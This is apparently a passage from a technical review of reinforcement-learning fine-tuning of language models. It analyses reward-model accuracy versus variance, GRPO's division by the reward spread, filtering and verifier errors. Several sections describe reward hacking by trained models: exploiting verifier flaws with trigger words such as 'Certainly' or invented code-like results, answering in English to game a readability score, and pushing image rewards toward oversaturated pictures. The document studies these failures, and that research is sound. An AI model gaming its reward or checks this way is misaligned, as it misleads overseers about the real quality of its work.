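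Razin and colleagues define a reward model's accuracy as the share of output pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. They contrast this with the reward variance, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled outputs:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y'))^2\big]$$

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, while the variance depends on the distances between them. For example, dividing every score by 10 leaves the accuracy unchanged but cuts the variance by a factor of 100.

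The paper describes training as a climb over a landscape in which each point is a setting of the model's parameters and the height is the expected reward. Accuracy determines whether a step that raises the proxy reward also raises the true reward, so a policy trained on an inaccurate proxy may climb in the wrong direction. Low variance flattens the landscape, so the policy hardly climbs.

Three theorems support this picture. One is the lower limit on training time that grows as the average proxy variance to the power −1/3. The 2023 bound on the gradient was not enough to prove it, because a gradient that is tiny at the start could grow quickly once the policy begins to move. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives vanish along with the gradient, so the flat region extends some way around the starting point. Without a KL penalty, the time $t_\gamma$ needed to raise the expected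 reward by $\gamma$ satisfies

$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{1-e^{-\gamma/9}}{8L^2J^2}\;\bar v^{-1/3}$$

where $L$ is the maximum output length, $\bar v$ is the average proxy variance at the start, and $J$ is the greatest sensitivity of the logits to the parameters at any time before $t_\gamma$. In principle $J$ could grow during training and weaken the limit.

Actual stalls can be much longer than the theorem's minimum time. In the two-output example, a tenfold cut in variance raises the actual time about ninefold, but raises the theorem's minimum by a factor of only 2.2.

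Another theorem compares two reward models that train the same policy. One ranks every output correctly, but its scores all lie within an interval of width $1/T$. Training with it takes time at least proportional to $T$, which can be arbitrarily large. The other gives a score of 1 to a single good output and scores near zero to all the rest, which it ranks in the wrong order. If there are 1,000 possible outputs, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. Yet training with it takes time at most proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the good output's starting probability. A more general version of the theorem allows almost any pair of accuracies.

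The contrast is a little less dramatic than it sounds, because the second reward model is wrong about nearly every pair but right about the pairs that matter most. The output it scores highest really is good. The theorem therefore shows that pairwise accuracy is a poor measure of direction and does not detect flatness. Multiplying the first model's scores by $T$ would also remove its disadvantage. But Razin and colleagues note that low variance can also arise when the reward model gives a high score to an output that the policy almost never writes. The scores then already span a wide range, so rescaling them would not help.

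Their remaining theorem states that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose a geometry problem has two good solutions, one using algebra and one using a diagram, and each of two reward models gives a high score to only one of them. A policy writes the algebraic solution 20% of the time and the diagram once in a million attempts. By the two-output formula, it takes about 3 units of time to reach even odds with the reward model that scores algebra highly and about 500,000 with the other. If the policy's two probabilities are swapped, so are the times. The theorem states this formally for policies that start with the same expected true reward, so neither reward model is better for training every policy.

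### The experiment with Pythia

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B against several reward models. They used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with outputs from various models, which they split into 33,135 examples for training reward models and 8,284 for training the policy.

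The researchers trained five proxy reward models on comparisons that ArmoRM had labelled. The proxies differed in the share of prompts whose comparisons used the policy's own outputs instead of those in UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model used ArmoRM's scores but divided them by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which did not change how it ranked the outputs to any given prompt. The researchers then trained the policy for six epochs with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each output's reward with the average for the other outputs to the same prompt. They repeated each run three times.

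| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of prompts with the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
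| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The researchers rescaled every reward model so that its scores had a total variance of about 1 across 5,000 outputs to 500 prompts. The variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of the total variance that lies within prompts. For ArmoRM that share is only a quarter. The rest is variance between prompts, which training cannot use because the advantage subtracts each prompt's average score.

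The slow reward model's average variance of 0.111 comes almost entirely from half of the prompts. On the other half, scores were shrunk 1,000-fold, which cuts their variance a million-fold and leaves the model almost completely flat there. The unshrunk half must therefore average about 0.22, close to the true reward's 0.256. Other shares of prompts and other shrinking factors gave similar trends.

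True reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training the proxies lost their lead, because true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. At any given level of true reward, the policy trained with the perfectly accurate model had a lower KL divergence from the starting policy. The experiment thus came close to showing both halves of the double dissociation in one setting, since true reward rose slowly without reward errors and rose quickly with them until the errors stopped or reversed the gains.

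After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with a reward model's variance and −0.283 with its accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.940, as one would expect if the two properties contribute separately.

The correlation between variance and the gain in proxy reward was even higher, at 0.982, but it is less informative because the same change in the policy automatically produces a larger gain when the reward varies more within prompts.

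These correlations rest on only six reward models. A standard 95% confidence interval for the 0.834 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. One of the six was also built to be accurate and slow, which probably explains much of the negative correlation for accuracy. Four further experiments with a smaller model, Pythia-1B, gave weaker results for variance alone:

| Setting | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Variance and accuracy combined |
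|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, different rescaling of rewards | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |
| Pythia-1B, different model as true reward | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |

The combination beat both single measures in every setting, although only narrowly in the last, where the five trained proxies had almost the same variance. This is fairly good evidence that a useful reward needs both properties, but weaker evidence that variance alone predicts how much a policy will improve.

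Tests with four public reward models also suggest that the two failures are separate. On Pythia-1B, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance of the four (0.549) and the lowest accuracy on the policy's outputs (0.639). It produced the largest gain in proxy reward (0.474) and the smallest in true reward (0.108). The best reward model for training that policy, GRM-Gemma-2-2B, had the lowest variance. Two Llama policies each had a different best reward model, as the theory predicts, but the Pythia result shows that variance does not always explain which reward model works best.

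*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a reward model's accuracy score on the benchmark is a strong guide to its performance in best-of-n sampling, but that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results with policy gradient. This fits the claim that policy gradient needs more than correct rankings.

Benchmark accuracy can also fail to reveal errors of direction. *R-Align* (2026) compared two language models used as judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored about equally on three benchmarks. The proxy reward rose steadily in training with either judge, so neither run stalled, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following. If accuracy governs direction, it must be accuracy on the outputs the policy comes to write, which a fixed benchmark may not contain.

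### Changing the geometry of training

Another argument for separation is that measuring step size differently could remove many stalls without correcting any errors in the reward.

Plain policy gradient takes the steepest step in the space of parameters. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* shows that if every output has its own logit, that logit changes at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage. Natural policy gradient instead takes the steepest step in the space of policies, measuring each step by how much it changes the output probabilities. It does this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive those probabilities are to the parameters.

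With one logit per output, this cancels the probability factor, so each logit changes at a rate equal to its output's advantage. Each update then multiplies an output's probability by exp(step size × advantage) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) identifies this as the classical multiplicative weights algorithm. With small steps and a single prompt, it is also exactly the exponential tilting described in the unified argument.

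In the two-output example, natural gradient therefore needs the same time as tilting to reach even odds:

$$T_{\text{natural}}(p_0)=\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

From $p_0=0.001$, natural gradient takes 6.9 units of time and plain policy gradient takes about 506. From one in a million, they take 13.8 and about 500,000. Because the two algorithms can use different learning rates, the ratios between these times matter less than how each time grows as $p_0$ falls. Each tenfold drop in $p_0$ adds about 2.3 units for natural gradient and multiplies the time for plain gradient by about ten.

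Natural gradient does not correct a wrong reward. According to *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025), the policy after any number of steps is the starting policy multiplied by the exponential of the accumulated values, then rescaled. If those values come from a faulty proxy, the policy moves towards the output the proxy scores highest, as it would with any effective optimiser. The stall on low-variance prompts therefore depends on how the algorithm converts parameters into probabilities, while the policy that training eventually reaches depends on the reward. This is a strong reason to think the two failures have different causes.

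Natural gradient serves here only as an argument. Razin and colleagues call it impractical for language models because it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, which for Pythia-2.8B would have about 8 billion billion entries. The natural-gradient calculation also leaves out the problem of sampling a rare good output.

Natural gradient does not remove every delay either. *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (2022) reports plateaus with it in some numerical examples. In theory, it still has a clear advantage on problems with many successive decisions, where plain softmax policy gradient can take exponential time or longer, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

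The more serious objection is that the path to the optimum depends on the optimiser. In the earlier example with an ordinary, a good and an exploitative output, natural gradient follows the tilted policies, so true reward peaks at only 0.167 before it falls. A numerical solution for plain policy gradient, with one logit per output, shows true reward climbing to about 0.95 after about 50 units of time, then falling towards −1.

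The same probability factor that causes stalls explains this. The good output starts out ten times as common as the exploitative one, so the plain gradient raises its logit much faster at first. Shang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind: if a proxy is wrong only about outputs that are sufficiently improbable at the start, training on it stays close to training on the true reward for a limited time, even with exact gradients. For the result to cover longer training, those outputs must be rarer at the start.

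Natural gradient would therefore not change the optimum of a wrong reward, but it could make overoptimisation begin much earlier, with the true reward peaking at a much lower level. The argument is more convincing about the two failures having separate causes than about their having separate cures, because plain gradient's neglect of rare outputs does harm when those outputs are good but helps when they are exploits.

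### Why the properties are hard to separate in practice

The theorem about different policies shows that variance depends on both the reward model and the policy. Accuracy does too. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B ranked 83.8% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the outputs of six different policies ranged from 70.0% to 76.3%. Both can therefore change as training changes what the policy writes.

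The two failures may also be linked. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives a connection between a reward model's accuracy and the flatness of the optimum that training reaches. It also reports that gradient size and reward accuracy were correlated during training, and that steering the policy towards flatter regions helped to keep the reward accurate. These results concern flatness at the end of training rather than at the start, so they do not contradict the theorems. But they make it too simple to say that accuracy affects only the direction of optimisation and variance only the flatness of the landscape.

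The spread of the scores can affect overoptimisation even if every ranking stays the same. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes PAR, a method that replaces an output's score with the Bradley–Terry probability that it beats a reference output. With a fixed reference, this preserves the order of the outputs, and so the accuracy, but compresses the differences between very high scores. The paper attributes the method's stability to the limit on the reward. If accuracy alone determined when overoptimisation begins, compressing the scores should make no difference.

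For a policy trained without a KL penalty, a defender of separation can rightly answer that PAR only slows the approach to the optimum and does not move it. But developers stop training long before the optimum, so speed matters. A larger reward scale makes true reward both rise and fall sooner. The proxy that trains a policy fastest may therefore also be the one the policy exploits soonest. *SimHack* (2026), which predicts when reward hacking will start, found that the onset shifts with the learning rate, model size and the number of sampled outputs, none of which changes the reward.

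Two distinct properties can also deteriorate for the same reason. The Pythia experiment contains a plausible example. As the share of prompts with the policy's own outputs fell from 100% to 0%, the proxy's variance fell at every step, from 0.630 to 0.314, and so did its accuracy on those outputs, from 0.660 to 0.587. Razin and colleagues also report that reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's outputs trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

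So a single defect, training data that does not resemble what the policy writes, seems to have lowered both reward variance and accuracy. But when the researchers first fine-tuned Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, the same change in the data lowered accuracy from 0.702 to 0.567 and hardly affected the variance (0.755 versus 0.746).

Reward errors can also cause stalls directly. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to write answers that satisfied two constraints at once, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, the policy could end up learning only the easier one with the half-point reward, but could learn both with the stricter reward.

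Low initial variance does not explain such a stall. If a policy satisfies the two constraints independently, one 50% of the time and the other 2%, a reward that gives half a point for each has a variance of 0.067, while the stricter reward, which requires both, has a variance of only 0.010. The reward with the higher initial variance can still train the policy less effectively, because its variance collapses once the policy settles on answers that earn half a point. Shang and colleagues make the same point about their theorem on mediocre outputs, in which the reward with the lower initial variance trains faster.

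In a variant of that theorem, one reward error produces both failures in succession. A common but bad output wrongly receives a middling proxy reward, and the policy first concentrates on it, then stalls there for a very long time. Shang and colleagues classify this as slow training rather than reward hacking, because the best output still has the highest proxy reward. But in their setting every other output has the same low true reward, and the best output becomes less likely as the policy approaches the stall. True reward therefore falls while proxy reward rises, which is overoptimisation by the step-by-step definition. The fall is small because the best output starts with a probability below 2%.

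## How dividing by the reward spread turns one failure into the other

GRPO can link the two failures in a more ordinary way, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. This keeps the average squared advantage at 1 as long as the rewards differ at all. The update therefore stays at full size as the rewards become more similar, and drops to zero only when they are all equal.

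Dividing by the reward spread matters when the task reward is the same for every output but another part of the reward varies. The policy then trains at full strength on that other part, which may be a small bonus for brevity or an error in a reward model.

### Five wrong answers

Suppose a policy answers a maths problem five times and is wrong every time. The developer has added a shaping term, a small extra reward or penalty meant to encourage a good habit. Here it is a penalty of 0.01 for every 100 tokens.

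| Length (tokens) | Reward | Advantage with division | Advantage without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.01 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 200 | −0.02 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| 300 | −0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | −0.04 | −0.71 | −0.01 |
| 500 | −0.05 | −1.41 | −0.02 |

The standard deviation of these rewards is 0.014, so dividing by it multiplies every difference by about 71. Training then reinforces the shortest wrong answer almost as strongly as it would normally reinforce a right one.

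If the 300-token answer had been right, its reward would be 0.97 and its advantage 2.00. The shortest and longest wrong answers would have advantages of −0.45 and −0.55, a gap of 0.10. When all five answers are wrong, the gap between those two answers is 2.83, so the length penalty has 28 times as much influence. If we don't divide by the reward spread, the gap is 0.04 in both cases.

Making the penalty smaller doesn't help, because dividing by the reward spread removes the scale of the differences. The constant added to the denominator, often one millionth, would halve the advantages only if the penalty were about 14,000 times smaller.

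True reward on this problem cannot fall, since every answer is already wrong. The damage occurs on other prompts, because the same parameters produce all the policy's answers. A policy that learns to give shorter wrong answers here may also give shorter answers to problems that need longer reasoning. If its accuracy then drops, more groups contain only wrong answers, and more of the training signal comes from the length penalty.

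With a plain right-or-wrong reward, the division does much less. Bay and Yearick prove that the GRPO update for a mixed group is then exactly

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average directions in parameter space that make the right and wrong answers more likely. Without the division, the factor is $\sigma^2$. In a group of eight, the smallest possible $\sigma$ above zero is 0.33, so the division enlarges an update about threefold at most. A right-or-wrong reward cannot produce a spread that is tiny but not zero. Something else has to vary.

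The best-known version of GRPO without the division is Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". According to *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), Dr. GRPO still subtracts the group average but drops the division by the standard deviation and a separate division by output length. The same paper gives the usual reason for dividing by the standard deviation, which is that it makes gradients less noisy and training more stable. The choice may hardly matter when answers are simply marked right or wrong. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths for 80 steps, and Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs, against 52.6% for ordinary GRPO.

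### What grows when scores cluster

A learned reward model almost never gives two outputs exactly the same score, so there is almost always some difference for the division to enlarge. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the consequences for image generation in *Pref-GRPO*. They trained FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. The reward models gave similar images tightly clustered scores, and dividing by the spread turned trivial gaps into large advantages, which the researchers call "illusory advantage".

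With the reward model HPSv2, the score kept rising while the images became oversaturated, and their quality collapsed at around step 160. With another, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered and it failed sooner, as the explanation predicts, but a comparison of two reward models is weak evidence.

The pictures are more convincing evidence than the measurements. Training with HPSv2 lowered a score for how well images matched their prompts from 61.3 to 58.8, but training with UnifiedReward raised it to 63.6. Three automatic measures of image quality not used in training rose slightly with both, so they evidently failed to capture the flaws visible in the images.

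Wang and colleagues also claim that the length of the gradient is proportional to $1/\sigma$ and so grows without limit as scores cluster. Their derivation writes each advantage as $\Delta r_i/\sigma$, where $\Delta r_i$ is the output's distance from the group average, and then treats $\sigma$ as a separate constant, even though the distances shrink with it. If every score in a group moves ten times closer to the average, the distances and $\sigma$ both fall tenfold, so the gradient stays the same. Dividing by $\sigma$ does multiply the plain gradient by $1/\sigma$, but the plain gradient is itself roughly proportional to $\sigma$.

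Dividing by the reward spread increases the share of error in the training signal. Suppose a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of two prompts, while true quality has a standard deviation of 1 on the first prompt and 0.01 on the second. Without the division, errors make up 2% of the combined variance of the advantages, because the second prompt contributes very little of that variance. With the division, both prompts contribute equally and errors make up 50%. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves the related result that, if nothing else changes, the lower limit on the noise in a prompt's divided gradient grows as one over the reward variance.

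A larger share of error does not by itself lower true reward, but the image model learned from errors that consistently favoured saturated or dark pictures.

In one control, *Pref-GRPO* kept UnifiedReward but replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other seven images that it outscored. The drift towards dark images became much weaker, even though GRPO still divided by the standard deviation. In a group of eight without ties, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.33. Eight nearly identical images therefore receive the same set of advantages as eight very different ones, from −1.53 to 1.53, so small gaps always become large advantages. The control may have worked because it stops one image with an outlying score from dominating its group, since ordinary GRPO can give such an image an advantage of 2.65. That is a different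 explanation from illusory advantage, so the result does not confirm that dividing small gaps by a small spread caused the drift.

### Agents that learn to be predictable

A cleaner test changes only the division. Wang (2026) ran this test in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, using Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters as agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An agent had up to 50 steps to complete a task and earned a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO compared four attempts at each task, and often all four failed.

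Wang then added a reward for prediction. At each step the agent predicted simple features of its next observation, such as its location, and a program scored the prediction between 0 and 1. The extra reward was the change in this score since the previous step, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.1. Over an attempt these changes add up to the last score minus the first, so the extra reward could total at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

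The bound gives no protection once GRPO divides by the spread. In a group where every attempt fails, let $s_i$ be the total change in prediction score on attempt $i$ and $p_i$ its penalties for invalid actions. The advantage is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{\lambda(s_i-\bar s)-(p_i-\bar p)}{\sigma+\epsilon}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma_s$ is that of the $s_i$, and $\epsilon$ is the tiny constant. The limit holds when the prediction reward causes nearly all of the spread, and it does not contain $\lambda$. If the penalties cause most of the spread instead, the prediction reward has little influence. So the proof does not say that the coefficient never matters, only that it cancels under this condition.

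An experiment with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 agreed with the proof. The largest advantages in all-fail groups were between 7.2 and 9.1, with no trend, and all three agents ended with a success rate of 1% or less. (Four numbers could not produce advantages that large. The software pooled the separate steps of all four attempts, up to 200 values, which raises the limit to about 14.)

All eleven runs that kept the prediction reward and the division throughout, without any countermeasure, collapsed. They covered three model sizes and several group sizes. In ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting their next observation perfectly, using all 50 steps and completing no tasks. Wang compares this to the "dark room" problem in neuroscience and philosophy, which asks why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't sit in a dark room.

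The 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate first rose to 34%, then began to fall at around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. As successes became rarer, more groups contained only failures, and in those groups the prediction reward supplied most of the signal. Wang tracked the share of all-fail groups in two runs, and in both it rose to 100% and stayed there.

Comparisons at this size show which ingredients the collapse needs. The success rates are averages over the last six validation checks, each on 32 tasks:

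| Prediction reward | Division | Other change | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | None | 49.5% |
| Yes | Yes | None | 1.0% |
| Yes | No | None | 51.6% |
| No | No | None | 52.6% |
| Yes | Yes | All-fail groups dropped | 39.6% |
| Random reward of equal variance | Yes | None | 23.4% |

Removing only the division fixed the failure. In a later evaluation on 140 tasks, the agent succeeded on 52.9% without the division and 0.7% with it. Even without the division, the prediction reward did not help, since the agent without that reward did at least as well.

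The last row shows that variance alone is not enough to cause a complete collapse. Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same variance, which the agent could not influence. Training suffered badly, but the success rate never got stuck at zero, because random numbers do not push the policy in any consistent direction. The agent could influence two other extra rewards, one for progress in prediction and one for recalling facts, and both varied within groups, but neither caused a complete collapse. The division must also have amplified the penalty for invalid actions, which was present in every run, including the healthy ones.

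Results from other algorithms support the same diagnosis. PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ did not collapse when trained with the prediction reward. REINFORCE++ divides by a standard deviation, but it computes that over the whole batch, so it doesn't rescale each group separately. GiGPO, which divides within groups, collapsed. Most of these comparisons use one run each, and all the main results come from one family of models and one design of prediction reward. The collapse also occurred in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the success rate fell from 60.4% to 1.0% in a small version and from 29.2% to 0.5% in a large one.

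Switching off the division can reverse the conversion. Wang tried this to rescue an agent that had been at zero success for 70 steps. The largest advantages fell from between 5 and 9 to about 0.1, but success stayed at zero in all 11 later checks, as one would expect of a vanishing gradient. The harmful pressure had gone, but every group still failed, so the task reward gave the agent nothing to learn from.

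### Filtering by outcome or by score

A common way to deal with uniform groups is to discard them. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops groups whose outputs are all right or all wrong and samples new prompts to refill the batch. In verl, a widely used training library, a setting determines which metric the filter compares. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, shows that this setting can matter a great deal when the reward includes a shaping term.

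Yu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with five answers per problem. An answer earned 1 if right and 0 if wrong, minus a length penalty that rose to 0.3 at 512 characters. If the filter compares task outcomes, it removes a group of five wrong answers. If it compares shaped scores, the group stays, because wrong answers of different lengths have different scores. The model started at an accuracy of about 0.715, and after 40 steps the results were:

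| Groups removed | GRPO, mean of four runs | Dr. GRPO, one run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.080 | 0.718 |
| Identical shaped scores | 0.040 | 0.747 |
| All right or all wrong | 0.754 | 0.738 |

The gap between 0.040 and 0.754 is far larger than the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 0.008 and 0.005. The score filter removed about two of the 32 groups in each batch while training was healthy, whereas the outcome filter removed between 16 and 24. The two failed versions ended up writing answers of roughly 3 to 18 tokens, too short to work through a problem. Three of the four runs in each row used the same random seed and differed only because of small irregularities in the software.

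Without the division, accuracy was between 0.718 and 0.747 whichever filter Yu used. The same pattern appeared with a 7-billion-parameter model on harder maths problems. GRPO scored 0.647 with the outcome filter and zero in the other two cases, while Dr. GRPO scored between 0.639 and 0.675 in all three. In a check with DAPO's official training code, changing only the filter setting moved the final accuracy from 0.160 to 0.763. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

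Dividing by the reward spread determines how strongly a shaping term affects training, but whether it does harm depends on the term, and not every term did. When Yu reversed the length penalty so that the longest wrong answers scored best, accuracy ended between 0.736 and 0.754 with all three filters. A term that favoured wrong answers in the correct format gave between 0.736 and 0.769. These were single runs of only 40 steps. A plausible reason for the difference is that a very short answer leaves out the solution, whereas a long or neatly formatted answer can still contain it.

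Yu attributes the collapse to groups of all-wrong answers, but groups of all-right answers may have contributed. A length penalty also varies within all-right groups, and dividing by the reward spread magnifies those differences, so the policy learns to shorten answers that are already right. With an initial accuracy above 70%, all-right groups were probably more common than all-wrong ones, and the outcome filter removed both. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes both routes to collapse. Under GRPO, a length penalty on wrong answers caused a collapse with a coefficient of just 0.01. When the penalty applied only to right answers, a second kind of collapse could follow as those answers became too short.

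For both Wang's agents and Yu's models, only the shaping term rose while true reward fell, so neither overoptimised its total reward in the strict sense. Yu's model began with an average shaped reward of roughly 0.4 and ended near zero. Even the longest right answer received 0.7, and no wrong answer could receive more than 0, so a policy that maximised the shaped reward would have stayed accurate. Wang's agents gave up a reward of 10 for one of at most 0.1. The division rescaled each group separately, which in effect changed the objective so that being brief among failures counted about as much as being right. The image models in *Pref-GRPO* fit the usual definition of overoptimisation better, because the score used in training rose.

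### Mixtures of rewards

A shaping term is a special case of a more general arrangement, in which a developer adds several rewards together. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove which of them GRPO will favour. For a very large group, the correlation between one reward $R_i$ and the advantage is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\ne i}\mathrm{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

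where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of $R_i$ and $\sigma$ that of the total. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this is simply $\sigma_i/\sigma$. Two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so training mostly follows the second.

The five wrong answers are the extreme case, because the task reward doesn't vary and the length penalty's correlation with the advantage is 1. If one of the five were right, the standard deviation would be 0.4 for the task reward and 0.014 for the length penalty, so the correlation would be only 0.035.

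Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into readable Japanese, using one score for accuracy and another, which varied more, for readability. GRPO raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, which earned a readability score of 0.99. A separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred this model's translations to those of the untrained model only 35.6% of the time. GRPO also raised readability and lowered accuracy for another model, Sarashina, but the judge preferred the result 66% of the time, so neglecting one score does not always make the translations worse overall.

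The division does not cause this imbalance within a group, because dividing a sum by a single number leaves the proportions of its parts unchanged. In a simpler test with 50 possible actions and three rewards of very different variance, Dr. GRPO also neglected the low-variance rewards. The division causes harm across groups by giving a group where only a minor reward varies as much weight as one where the main reward varies. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) similarly notes that an added length term keeps a fixed weight in the reward even when the task reward barely distinguishes between outputs. If the length term multiplies the task reward instead, it has no effect on a group of answers that all earn zero.

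Dropping the division can also bring back the original failure. *GDPO* (2026) trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the correct format. Averaged over five runs, ordinary GRPO produced the correct format 76.3% of the time. GRPO without the division produced it 0% of the time, although its accuracy was almost the same. The paper attributes this to instability, but the format reward never improved during training, so it may have been too small a part of the signal for the policy to learn from.

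### Random and exploitable verifier errors

Even a right-or-wrong reward can vary for reasons other than correctness if the verifier, the program that checks the answers, makes mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which depend only on whether an answer is right, from systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the answer, such as its format. The policy can exploit a systematic error if the verifier rewards wrong answers that have that feature and the policy can produce them often enough to learn the feature.

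Random errors mostly slow training. If the verifier accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, the average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

With 20% false acceptances and 10% false rejections, $J$ is 0.7. Before any division by the reward spread, the expected gradient points in the correct direction at 70% of its normal size. Wrong answers receive more reward on average than correct ones only if $J$ is negative.

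*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested this on short Python programming problems with Qwen3 8B. The main experiment picked groups at random and reversed every test result in them. At error rates up to 20%, the final score was within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% that the model reached with correct results, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. Each setting had three to six runs, and the uncertainty allows for a loss of up to 2.9 points at the 20% rate.

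Errors that flip every result in a group are unusually mild for GRPO, because a uniform group remains uniform. If each output's result flips independently, equally good answers can receive different rewards. With a 10% error rate, the verifier accepts at least one answer in 57% of groups of eight wrong answers. If it accepts just one, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 2.65, the same as for a single right answer among seven wrong ones. Plesner and colleagues found that errors in individual outputs hurt more than whole-group errors. At a 10% rate, the best score was 86.4% with individual errors and 89.1% with whole-group errors, though the lower figure comes from only two runs.

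Even these false contrasts do limited harm, because each one reinforces a different kind of wrong answer. In a single run of the GSM8K experiment with the outcome filter, Yu randomly flipped 15% of outcomes. The share of groups that survived the filter rose from 22% to 69%, because the flips gave many uniform groups mixed outcomes, but the corrected accuracy was still 0.756.

Systematic errors can be far worse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on sums of decimal numbers, using verifiers with deliberate flaws. With a correct verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Random errors delayed the improvement but hardly changed the final accuracy. A verifier that wrongly rejected right answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

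Flaws that rewarded wrong answers had more varied effects. When the verifier accepted answers that were only approximately right, the models learned to produce those. By about step 50, nearly every output earned the full reward, and training stalled well below the best accuracy. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models began their answers with that word and otherwise reasoned mostly correctly, so accuracy again levelled off. When the accepted word was "python", the models wrote code-like text with invented results, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

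To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average true advantage of outputs that contained a given trigger. If a trigger was common at the start and its outputs were worse than average, training tended to collapse. If its outputs were better than average, accuracy usually reached a plateau. Rare triggers with bad outputs tended to disappear before they could do harm. The verifier's overall error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. When the verifier accepted approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, it made fewer errors at the start, but the models trained with it were worse.

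In these runs the two failures occur in the reverse order. The policy first exploits an error, and then the reward becomes uniform, which stops the training. The division is also not essential, since Egashira and colleagues report similar results with Dr. GRPO, which omits it. If an exploitable error is common enough, the plain gradient can train the policy to exploit it. The division matters most when the harmful signal is so small that the plain gradient would hardly have changed the policy.

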